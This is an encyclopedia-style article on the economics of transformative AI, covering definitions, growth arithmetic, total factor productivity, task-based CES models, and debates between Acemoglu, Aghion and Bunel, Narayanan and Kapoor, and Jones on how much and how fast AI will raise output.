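# Transformative AI in economics: growth, labour and the race to build it

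## What transformative AI means, and the economics needed to discuss it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A philanthropic grantmaker introduced the term in 2016 to describe the kind of AI that concerned it most. Economists now use it when studying how growth, wages and the division of income would change if machines could do most of the work that people are now paid to do. A separate literature, much of it in game theory, covers competition among the companies and states trying to build such systems. Researchers in both areas disagree deeply, but some of their disagreements are only apparent, because they use "transformative" for changes of very different sizes.

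### Definitions by effect

The usual starting point is a post by Holden Karnofsky, who was then running the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that sets off a transition as large as the agricultural or the industrial revolution, or larger. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which a system could satisfy in any of three ways:

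- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

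Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed version would quite likely meet the rough one, but neither strictly implies the other.

The test about jobs and wages uses a list of tasks fixed at 2016 so that its threshold doesn't shift over time. Other proposed thresholds, such as AI that can do 80 percent of human tasks, do shift, because people take up new tasks as machines take over old ones. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an early draft of a research agenda, that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800. The drawback of a fixed list is that it becomes outdated.

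Open Philanthropy later published a short note saying that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition underestimated the change he had in mind, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was common and usually meant something much smaller. The note charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far bigger than anything that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or what people call the second and third industrial revolutions. The note added that developments in AI might more or less lock in a transition decades before most of its effects arrive, much as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been inevitable by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. Ordinary growth figures today are therefore weak evidence about whether such a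 transition has begun.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to sort out the confusion by splitting the term into levels. In their account, every level involves practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

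- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- Plain transformative AI reaches most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a pervasive rise in productivity is one sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI shifts the very measures by which people track human progress, and only this level matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

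So an economist who calls AI "transformative, like electricity" and a forecaster who follows Karnofsky are talking about different levels. They could agree on every fact about the technology and still appear to disagree. (The industrial revolution is itself an awkward comparison for a single technology, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede, since historians do not agree that the steam engine or any other one invention caused it. They reply that AI is a cluster of technologies too.)

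Economists who borrowed the historical comparison have tended to add speed to it, which Karnofsky's wording does not specify. *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), an essay collection from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, describes economic change comparable to the Industrial Revolution but much faster and broader.

Definitions by growth rate specify how fast growth must be for AI to count as transformative. The most demanding one in common use requires real output to grow by at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the average of the industrial era. Growth at around that rate is called explosive growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this definition in the draft of their research agenda but don't adopt it. According to a summary by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the finished version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek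 and Agrawal, 2025), sets a much lower threshold, defining transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. The arithmetic below shows how far apart the two thresholds are.

### Ability and effect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) generally means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, whatever its effects. Karnofsky intended his own term, transformative AI, to be less restrictive. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did while lacking many other human abilities, and it would then be transformative without being AGI.

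Conversely, AGI might not be transformative. A machine that matched people at every intellectual task would be AGI, but it might not affect measured growth if it cost more to run than people's salaries, or if firms were slow to adopt it. Karnofsky thought AGI would very likely, but not certainly, meet his definition of transformative AI.

The line between the two terms has blurred in recent economics. In September 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the American organisation through which economists circulate much of their work, published *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), a volume of sixteen studies. It grew out of a conference at Stanford a year earlier, where the editors told contributors to suspend disbelief and assume the existence of a technology that their introduction describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center",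 a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They take this to mean millions of systems that equal or surpass the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. This definition is based on ability, at a level close to AGI or beyond it, and has no growth threshold.

An economist who wants to find out how transformative AI would affect growth has to start from what the machines can do, usually the share of tasks they can take over, and work out the effect. Defining transformative AI as AI that multiplies growth by ten is fine for describing a future, but it makes a model circular because it assumes the result the model is meant to derive.

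### What has held steady

Economists usually judge claims of a break in economic history against the Kaldor facts, regularities that the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed around 1960. The two that matter here are that output per person grows at a steady rate and that workers receive a roughly steady share of national income.

American growth has been remarkably steady. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, puts it at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that includes the arrival of electrification, the car, antibiotics and the computer. At that rate, income rises about twentyfold over the period. Economists who discuss transformative AI insist on speed because even a change this large can happen without growth accelerating in any one lifetime.

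The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. With $w$ for the average wage, $L$ for the number of workers and $Y$ for output,

$$s_L = \frac{wL}{Y}$$

In the United States, the labour share has been about three fifths, but it has drifted down since about 2000, so it has not been entirely steady. The average wage equals the labour share times output per worker, so a growth forecast alone is not enough to predict pay. For example, if output per worker rose tenfold while the labour share fell from 60 percent to 6 percent, the average wage would not change.

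Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the growth models, tie the term to these regularities. In an earlier abstract, they write that AI may be transformative in the sense that it may break one or both of them. Economists can apply this test to national accounts. It is undemanding on growth, since it specifies no rate. It also covers a case that the other growth-based definitions leave out, in which output still grows at 2 percent but labour's share of it collapses.

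### Growth arithmetic

Small differences in annual growth compound into very large ones. If output is to multiply by a factor $F$ in $T$ years, the growth rate it needs is

$$g = F^{1/T} - 1$$

Doubling in 15 years takes $2^{1/15} - 1$, or 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold rise in 15 years takes 16.6 percent.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Multiple after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
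| 2% | 35 | 116 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 50 | 2 |
| 15% | 5 | 16 | 8 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 15 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 9 | 51 |

An economy growing at 30 percent a year would grow more in 15 years than US output per person has grown since the 1870s. Several Asian economies sustained growth of 4.7 percent a year in the twentieth century while catching up with richer ones, but no country already at the technological frontier has kept that up for long.

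People often confuse a rise in the level of output with a rise in its growth rate. Suppose AI gives the economy a one-time productivity gain of 10 percent, spread over ten years. Growth would be about one percentage point higher for that decade and then return to its earlier rate. If growth instead stayed one point higher permanently, the economy would be about 65 percent larger after fifty years than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would keep widening. The two cases are hard to distinguish with only a decade of data.

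All of this assumes that the statistics measure what AI produces. Coyle and Poquiz, whose chapter Agrawal and colleagues summarise in their introduction, argue that gross domestic product (GDP) systematically misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. If they are right, the economy could reach a threshold defined by GDP growth late, or never, even if living standards changed a good deal.

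### Total factor productivity

An economy can produce more because it has more workers and machines, or because it gets more out of the ones it has. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) identifies labour productivity, or GDP per hour worked, as the most common measure of the second. But labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment, even if they use their workers and machines no more efficiently. Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this by counting both capital and labour as inputs.

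Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists take the growth of output, subtract what the growth of capital and labour would account for, and call the rest TFP growth. Writing $g$ for growth rates and $\alpha$ for the part of income that goes to capital,

$$g_{TFP} = g_Y - \alpha g_K - (1-\alpha) g_L$$

Take an economy in which capital earns a third of income, output and capital both grow at 3 percent a year, and the workforce grows at 1 percent. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for two thirds of a point. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

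*AI and the Economy* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can raise output. AI systems are an additional form of capital, so buying more of them raises output just as buying more lorries does. AI may also raise TFP by improving efficiency, decisions and innovation. A boom in data centres can therefore lift GDP for some years with little change in TFP.

In the example, output per worker grows at 2 percent, faster than TFP, because better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output, and the new capital raises output again. In the long run, this feedback makes output per worker grow $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as TFP, which is 1.5 times as fast here.

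The definition by TFP therefore implies TFP growth of three to five times 1.3 percent, or 4 to 6.7 percent a year. In the long run, that supports growth in output per worker of 6 to 10 percent a year, which doubles output per worker every 7 to 12 years. Such growth would be unprecedented in a rich country but still far below 30 percent. So an economist can expect transformative AI as Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it and still think explosive growth unrealistic.

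### Tasks, and how well they stand in for each other

TFP is a residual, so measuring it doesn't show how AI will change it. To study that, most economists who work on automation use a task model, in which output comes from many tasks. In a hospital, these include reading scans, keeping records, setting bones and calming frightened people. Labour or capital performs each task, and automation moves tasks from labour to capital.

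Everything then depends on how the tasks combine. The usual choice is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With $y_i$ for the amount of task $i$ that gets done and $a_i$ for its weight, the weights adding up to one,

$$Y = \left( \sum_i a_i \, y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} \right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The number $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally it is the percentage by which buyers shift their mix of two tasks when the relative price of those tasks changes by one percent:

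$$\sigma = -\frac{d \ln (y_1/y_2)}{d \ln (p_1/p_2)}$$

A small example shows why the value of $\sigma$ matters so much. Suppose there are two tasks of equal weight, one done by machines and the other by people. Both tasks start at 1, so output is 1 and each side earns half the income. Then only the machines improve. The table gives the results for different values of $\sigma$, assuming that machines and workers each earn what their last unit adds to output.

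| $\sigma$ | Output, machine task ×10 | Output, machine task ×100 | Output, machine task without limit | Labour share, machine task ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling | 24% |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | no ceiling | 9% |

With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the human task is a bottleneck. A hundred times more machine work does not even double output, and most of the income goes to the people doing the scarce task. With $\sigma$ at 2 the same machines multiply output thirtyfold, and most of the income goes to whoever owns them. The technology is identical in every row. (At exactly 1 the formula divides by zero, and economists use its limit, in which each task keeps a fixed part of income.)

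The table is based on a fixed division of tasks between people and machines, but automation shifts tasks from people to machines. Workers lose the income from those tasks even when $\sigma$ is low. The shift also relieves a bottleneck that improving machines at their existing tasks could not. Whether a low $\sigma$ protects wages therefore depends on whether any bottleneck tasks remain for people to do.

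Two kinds of substitution are easy to confuse here. The first is between machines and workers within a task, where a machine that can do the task at all may replace the worker perfectly. The second is between tasks, and $\sigma$ measures it by how far more scans read can make up for fewer bones set. The research agenda's draft lists separate measurements for how readily AI and robots replace labour in various jobs, how readily consumers swap the resulting products for one another, and what share of tasks machines can perform outright.

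The task model also helps explain TFP. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a task model with $\sigma$ below 1 to reinterpret past American growth. In their account, the machines doing a task improve faster than people do, so the economy gains when a task passes from people to machines and keeps gaining as the machines get better. They attribute part of what looks like unexplained productivity growth to this shift of tasks to machines.

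### Where new ideas come from

The other source of TFP growth is research. Here the workhorse is semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones developed in the 1990s. Its premise is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easier discoveries first, so each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the one before. With $A$ for the level of technology (which TFP measures) and $R$ for research input,

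$$g_A = \theta \, \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time get in each other's way or duplicate results, and $\beta$ says how steeply ideas get harder to find.

If $R$ stayed constant, $A$ would keep rising, the fraction would keep shrinking, and growth would fall towards zero. Steady growth therefore requires research input to keep growing, and the long-run growth rate of $A$ is $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $R$. If, for illustration, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 3, sustaining the 1.3 percent TFP growth of the earlier example requires research input to grow by about 4 percent a year, doubling about every 18 years. On this theory, the steady 2 percent growth in the Kaldor facts depended on research effort growing throughout the period.

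If research input doubles once, on top of its trend, growth in technology doubles at first, then falls back to its old rate, leaving technology about 26 percent above the path it would have followed. In older theories of endogenous growth, where $\beta$ is zero, the same doubling would raise the growth rate permanently. So the value of $\beta$ largely determines whether a burst of research by machines has a temporary or a lasting effect on growth. The formula also does not specify who does the research. Until recently $R$ meant people with laboratories and computers, and the supply of people grows slowly. If AI systems could do research, firms could manufacture more of this input.

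### Two questions

Views on transformative AI divide over two questions. The first is what it would do to output and wages. Economists who accept every formula above still reach very different answers, because they disagree about how many tasks machines will take over and how fast, about $\sigma$, and about how steeply ideas get harder to find. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which surveys this literature, notes that one paper by Korinek and Suh has scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI.

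The other question is how competition affects the way developers build the technology. A developer here is any company or state project working on the most capable systems. If there is a prize for arriving first and safety work slows developers down, they may take more risk than is good even for themselves, or their own stake in avoiding a disaster may hold them back. The formulas above leave out such a disaster, but a few growth economists have begun to include one. The same survey lists a paper in which Jones weighs growth from AI against existential risk, and another in which Acemoglu and Lensman find that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and those who adopt it do not bear them in full.

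## The view that the gains will be modest and slow

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2024, made the best-known low forecast of what AI will add to output. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), he multiplied four published numbers and concluded that AI would raise American TFP by a total of about two thirds of one percent over ten years. Other economists find this startlingly low. Two computer scientists at Princeton support the modest view for a different reason. They think organisations will take decades to put even very capable AI to full use.

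### Acemoglu's calculation

The calculation uses Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, which links savings in one part of an economy to productivity in the whole. If a task makes up 5 percent of the value of output and becomes 10 percent cheaper to do, the economy can produce the same goods with about 0.5 percent less input, so TFP rises by about 0.5 percent. Firms will also rearrange their work in response. But in a competitive economy they were already using their resources about as well as they could, so the rearranging adds very little if the saving is small. With $s$ for the share of GDP in the affected tasks and $\pi$ for the average cost saving in them,

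$$\Delta \ln TFP \approx s \times \pi$$

Acemoglu splits each of these terms in two, which gives him four inputs.

- Tasks that AI could speed up considerably make up 19.9 percent of GDP. This comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated tasks by whether a large language model could cut the time they take.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23 percent of those tasks. Svanberg and colleagues arrived at this figure for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, by comparing the cost of a system with the wages it would save.
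- In those tasks, AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. This is the average of two experiments, in which AI tools raised the output of customer service staff by 14 percent and of professionals doing writing tasks by 40 percent.
- Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of the affected tasks, and the saving applies only to that part.

The first two inputs give $s$, which is 4.6 percent, and the last two give $\pi$, which is 14.4 percent:

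$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 = 0.0066$$

Acemoglu's estimated gain is 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. In a column for Fortune (2024), he defended the small share of tasks he expected AI to affect by pointing to the models' unreliability. Doctors could use AI in diagnosis and prescribing, he wrote, but only if the models became much more reliable.

Two other figures, 0.71 and 0.55 percent, still circulate. They come from the April 2024 draft, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution discussed in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The draft seems to have used a labour share of 57 percent, which would explain most of the difference between 0.71 and 0.66. The 0.55 figure includes a further reduction for tasks that are hard to learn. The experiments covered work in which success is easy to recognise. Acemoglu expects smaller savings in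 the many other tasks where the right decision depends on context and nobody can score the result objectively.

### The same formula with other inputs

A few months later, Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France ran the same calculation in *AI and Growth* (2024). They estimated that AI would add 0.68 percentage points to TFP growth every year for a decade, ten times Acemoglu's figure. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that lets readers try their own values, lists the two sets of inputs side by side. The last column below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and replaces his inputs one after another.

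| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

The first two inputs account for a factor of 6.5 out of the ten.

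Acemoglu seems to have the better evidence on exposure. His 20 percent comes from a study that rated individual tasks, and another study using that approach found 18.5 percent for rich countries. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from an International Monetary Fund paper that estimated exposure from the abilities each job requires. They acknowledge that this figure measures a share of tasks, not GDP, and assume the two are close.

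On profitability, Aghion and Bunel have the stronger case. The 23 percent figure is the share that was worth automating at the prices of the time, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues projected that the profitable share would reach about 50 percent within ten years if costs fell by 22 percent a year, roughly the recent trend in the price of computing, and about 80 percent if costs halved every year. Both papers, however, apply results for computer vision to AI in general.

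The difference in cost savings comes down to the choice of experiments. Aghion and Bunel add a study of programmers, who gained 56 percent with an AI assistant. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrow. They also count 25 percent for customer service staff instead of 14, since the gain grew over the first few months. (Both papers treat a rise in output per hour as an equal fall in cost. Strictly, a worker who produces 40 percent more per hour costs 29 percent less per unit, so both overstate the saving a little.)

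Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points a year their median estimate, and it is near the middle of the 0.07 to 1.24 points their input ranges allow. But to get it, they used a value for exposure near the top of its range and the highest value for the cost saving. The midpoints of the input ranges give about 0.43 points.

Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with two earlier waves of technology. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories electrified in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States when firms took up computers and the internet after 1995. If AI resembles either wave, it should add about as much, but the comparison doesn't show that AI does resemble them. These figures fit well with their other estimate of 0.68 points of TFP growth. Output per worker grows about one and a half times as fast as TFP in the long run, so that estimate corresponds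 to about one point of labour productivity growth. Both earlier waves ended after a decade or so, and Aghion and Bunel expect the same of this one once firms have finished adopting AI. They repeated both estimates in a later newspaper column, *Ignore the doomsayers*.

Most other estimates of this kind are closer to Aghion and Bunel's than to Acemoglu's. *Miracle or Myth*, a study published by the OECD, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected the gains separately for 65 American industries and found a total of up to 0.9 points. *AI Economics* (2026) reports a higher range of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which Anthropic calculated from records of how people use its AI system, Claude. That range needs more caution because Anthropic sells Claude and people presumably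 bring it the tasks it does well.

Even the higher figures are modest by the standards of transformative AI. The illustrative economy in the previous section had TFP growth of 1.3 percent a year. Aghion and Bunel's estimate would raise that to 2 percent, and the top of their range would raise it to about 2.5 percent. The TFP-based definition of transformative AI requires growth of at least about 4 percent.

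### AI as normal technology

Hulten's theorem doesn't explain how long firms take to adopt a technology. Acemoglu represents adoption with a single input, the share of exposed tasks in which firms will use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, centre their argument on how long adoption takes.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, both of which changed most of economic life. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They expect its economic and social effects to be transformative but slow, "on the timescale of decades", a phrase quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

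They separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as a better language model. Innovation turns the methods into products people can use. Diffusion spreads those products through the economy, and includes the changes people and organisations make to benefit from them. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell gives an example from legal work. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. By this account, most of the progress in generative AI so far has been invention.

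The gaps between the stages can be wide. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan stresses that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. Inc. Russia reports an example from Acemoglu, who has dictated his writing since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. The latest version of his software is said to be 99 percent accurate, but the remaining 1 percent can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every letter. A tool this accurate may save much less than 99 percent of the work if a person must find the mistakes.

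The need for safety slows diffusion further. Where mistakes can injure people, organisations want evidence before they trust a new system, and gathering it takes time however good the system is. According to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the essay, many systems in such fields still rely on decades-old statistical tools.

Organisations have to change as well, and electrification shows how long that can take. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with every machine driven by one central shaft, and gained little. As Aghion and Bunel recount, the gains did not come until the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention. By then small motors let each machine run on its own, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work.

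*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement by Narayanan and Kapoor, extends the argument to AI that improves itself. They write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on what it can do "are (and should be) external to those systems". If so, faster progress in the laboratory would do little to speed up the economy.

This is the boldest part of the thesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Factory owners had to rebuild existing plants, while a new firm can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Capable AI could also do much of the work of innovation, since building products largely means writing software. These objections are strongest for software and office work, and much weaker for medicine, where a trial can't run faster than the patients respond. The words "and should be" also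 suggest that the limits are partly a matter of policy. If so, the prediction of slow change depends on governments and firms choosing to keep those limits, and competition may push them to loosen them.

Slow diffusion is also compatible with a large eventual effect. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that diffusion will take decades, AI could still meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative, which has no deadline.

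### Small changes and large ones

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and it works well for the changes Acemoglu considers. The task model of the previous section provides a check. Suppose tasks worth 4.6 percent of output become 14.4 percent more productive. Output rises by 0.58 percent if $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by 0.64 percent if $\sigma$ is 2. Hulten's formula gives 0.66 percent, so $\sigma$ makes little difference given Acemoglu's inputs.

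The approximation fails for large changes. In the earlier two-task example, a hundredfold improvement in the machines' half of the work raised output less than twofold when $\sigma$ was 0.5 and thirtyfold when $\sigma$ was 2. Hulten's formula gives a tenfold rise in both cases because it holds the machines' share of income fixed.

Acemoglu's estimate also takes the list of affected tasks as given. That list reflects what raters in 2023 thought language models could do, and his figure of 27 percent for labour cost savings comes from people who used the AI tools of that period to do their own work faster. A machine that does the whole task saves nearly all of the labour cost. If the saving is 100 percent, the same 4.6 percent of tasks yields a gain of 2.4 percent.

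If machines could do all work at almost no cost, every input except the labour share would be 100 percent, and the formula would give a one-time gain of 53.5 percent. But machines in such an economy could also build more machines and do research, so output might keep growing without more workers. The formula includes neither process. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate excludes research and may therefore be a lower bound, though they add that weak competition among AI suppliers could lower it.

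None of this refutes Acemoglu's forecast. He says himself that his theorem applies only as long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper. His estimate is reasonable for a decade in which AI remains a tool for a limited set of tasks, but it isn't evidence that AI will stay that limited.

Whether a gain is modest also depends on how long it takes. *From AI boom to economic bust*, a Korea Times column by an Oxford researcher, argues that AI could at best double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking. These make up a fifth of the American and British economies, so total output would rise by "only 20 percent". Over ten years, that would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, which would nearly double the American rate and exceed the top of Aghion and Bunel's range.

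### What Acemoglu has revised

Acemoglu has changed his account of the technology since 2024, but not his forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 percent over the decade. In an essay published that autumn, Acemoglu repeated his view that AI will take over about 5 percent of what people do within ten years and add about 1.5 percent to GDP. The GDP figure is higher partly because better technology leads firms to invest more.

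According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu concedes in the essay that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. He thinks the forecast is holding up anyway, because few applications are both easy to adopt and able to change how firms produce. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford disagrees, pointing in Fortune (2026) to American productivity growth of about 2.7 percent in 2025. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that Acemoglu calls the 5 percent "no more than a guesstimate".

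Acemoglu's reasoning for his forecast seems to have shifted. The paper used the costs of computer vision to estimate that firms will automate about a quarter of exposed tasks. The essay bases a similar share on how slowly electricity and computers spread. Falling prices would therefore weaken the forecast less, and his argument is now close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

On jobs he sounds more alarmed than his forecast suggests. In October 2026 he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that American unemployment could triple within a decade in the worst case, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*. He also contrasted the roughly 80 years of the Industrial Revolution's first phase with an AI transformation happening in one or two. With unemployment at around 4 percent, a tripling would put another 8 percent of the workforce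 out of work, more than the 5 percent of work that he expects AI to take over. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a worst case isn't a forecast, but he evidently gives some weight to an outcome far from his central estimate.

According to Dünya's *Nobel ödüllü Daron Acemoğlu'ndan yapay zeka uyarısı*, a Turkish report on the June interview, Acemoglu said that large productivity gains would require AI close to AGI, and that today's language models are still far from replacing human judgement. His forecast therefore assumes that nothing close to AGI will come into wide use within ten years. Asked on *60 Minutes* whether some human activities would stay beyond the reach of machines, he answered "today, absolutely", and added that he doesn't know what AI will be capable of in 15 years.

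## The view that hard-to-automate work will limit growth

Acemoglu's forecast depends on AI remaining a tool for a limited set of tasks. Other economists accept that machines may come to do most of what people now do, and do it far better, but still doubt that growth will take off soon. They argue that if production also needs tasks that machines can't do, the supply of that work will limit total output. Charles Jones of Stanford, who developed semi-endogenous growth theory, calls such tasks weak links.

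### Baumol's cost disease

The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the American economist William Baumol was studying the finances of orchestras and theatres. Performing a string quartet takes the same four players and the same half hour as it did in 1800, while a factory worker now produces many times more. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and they see it in teaching, nursing and haircuts too.

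The disease slows growth when the two kinds of work are poor substitutes, so that σ is below 1. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the price of one kind of work, relative to the other, falls to a quarter of what it was. Buyers shift towards the cheaper work, but only enough to double its relative quantity, so relative spending on it halves. As this continues, the cheaper work shrinks as a share of all spending, and further improvements in it add less and less to total output. Agriculture, for example, has improved enormously and now makes up about 1 percent of American GDP, partly because people can only eat so much.

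Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. In their model, machines take over a growing share of the tasks involved in producing both goods and ideas. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci summarise the result in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026): AI that generates ideas could in principle send growth to infinity, but the sectors that are hard to improve keep it bounded. Jones and Tonetti point out that growth can still explode in the model if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

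The approach also helps explain why growth and the labour share stayed steady through two centuries of automation. Capital's share of income rises when machines take over a task, but falls when they improve at tasks they already do, because those tasks get cheaper. Benjamin Jones and a co-author later showed that these two effects can offset each other while automation is far from complete.

Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University also used the argument against forecasts of explosive growth. Open Philanthropy asked him to review a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, which suggested that growth could reach 30 percent a year this century. Jones replied that the better technologies get, the more people are "left struggling with what those technologies don't do", according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*.

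### A worked example

Take an economy with many equal tasks, all of which people do at first, and let σ be 0.5. The CES formula then becomes a simple average of reciprocals:

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \text{average of } \frac{1}{y_i}$$

Each task's output starts at 1, so total output is 1. Machines then take over half the tasks and do them for free, in unlimited amounts, so $1/y_i$ falls to zero for those tasks. If the displaced workers stay idle, or keep doing work that no longer matters, total output doubles, as in the earlier two-task example. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets twice as much labour, the average of $1/y_i$ falls to one quarter, and total output quadruples.

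In general, with $\beta$ for the share of tasks that machines have taken over, output rises by the factor

$$(1-\beta)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}} \text{ if workers stay,} \qquad (1-\beta)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}} \text{ if they move.}$$

| Automated share β | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
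| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Output stays finite in every cell, even though the machines are infinitely productive, but a hundredfold rise is a loose limit. Even with bottlenecks, growth is slow only if β rises slowly.

Each further step in β adds more than the one before. With σ at 0.3 and workers moving, increasing the automated share from 0 to 10 percent raises output by 16 percent, while increasing it from 80 to 90 percent raises output by 170 percent. This fits Jones's (2026) argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. His example is that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

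### The evidence on σ

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, a value they take from other research rather than estimating it themselves. Most of that research measures how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. A review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper bounds on σ. When wages rise, firms can use more of what machines already produce, and they can also give machines more tasks. The estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the first.

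The share of income that goes to computing is further evidence. Jones notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. In the American private business sector, the share of value added going to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 percent. If σ were above 1, better computers and the transfer of more tasks to them would both have raised this share. The fall is hard to explain unless σ is below 1, at least between computing and the rest of the economy. The figures come from statistics published in 2024, before most of the spending on AI data centres.

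There is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but its exact value matters a great deal. If machines take over 90 percent of tasks and workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises 27-fold with σ at 0.3 and about 2,000-fold with σ at 0.7. Published estimates of σ span that whole range.

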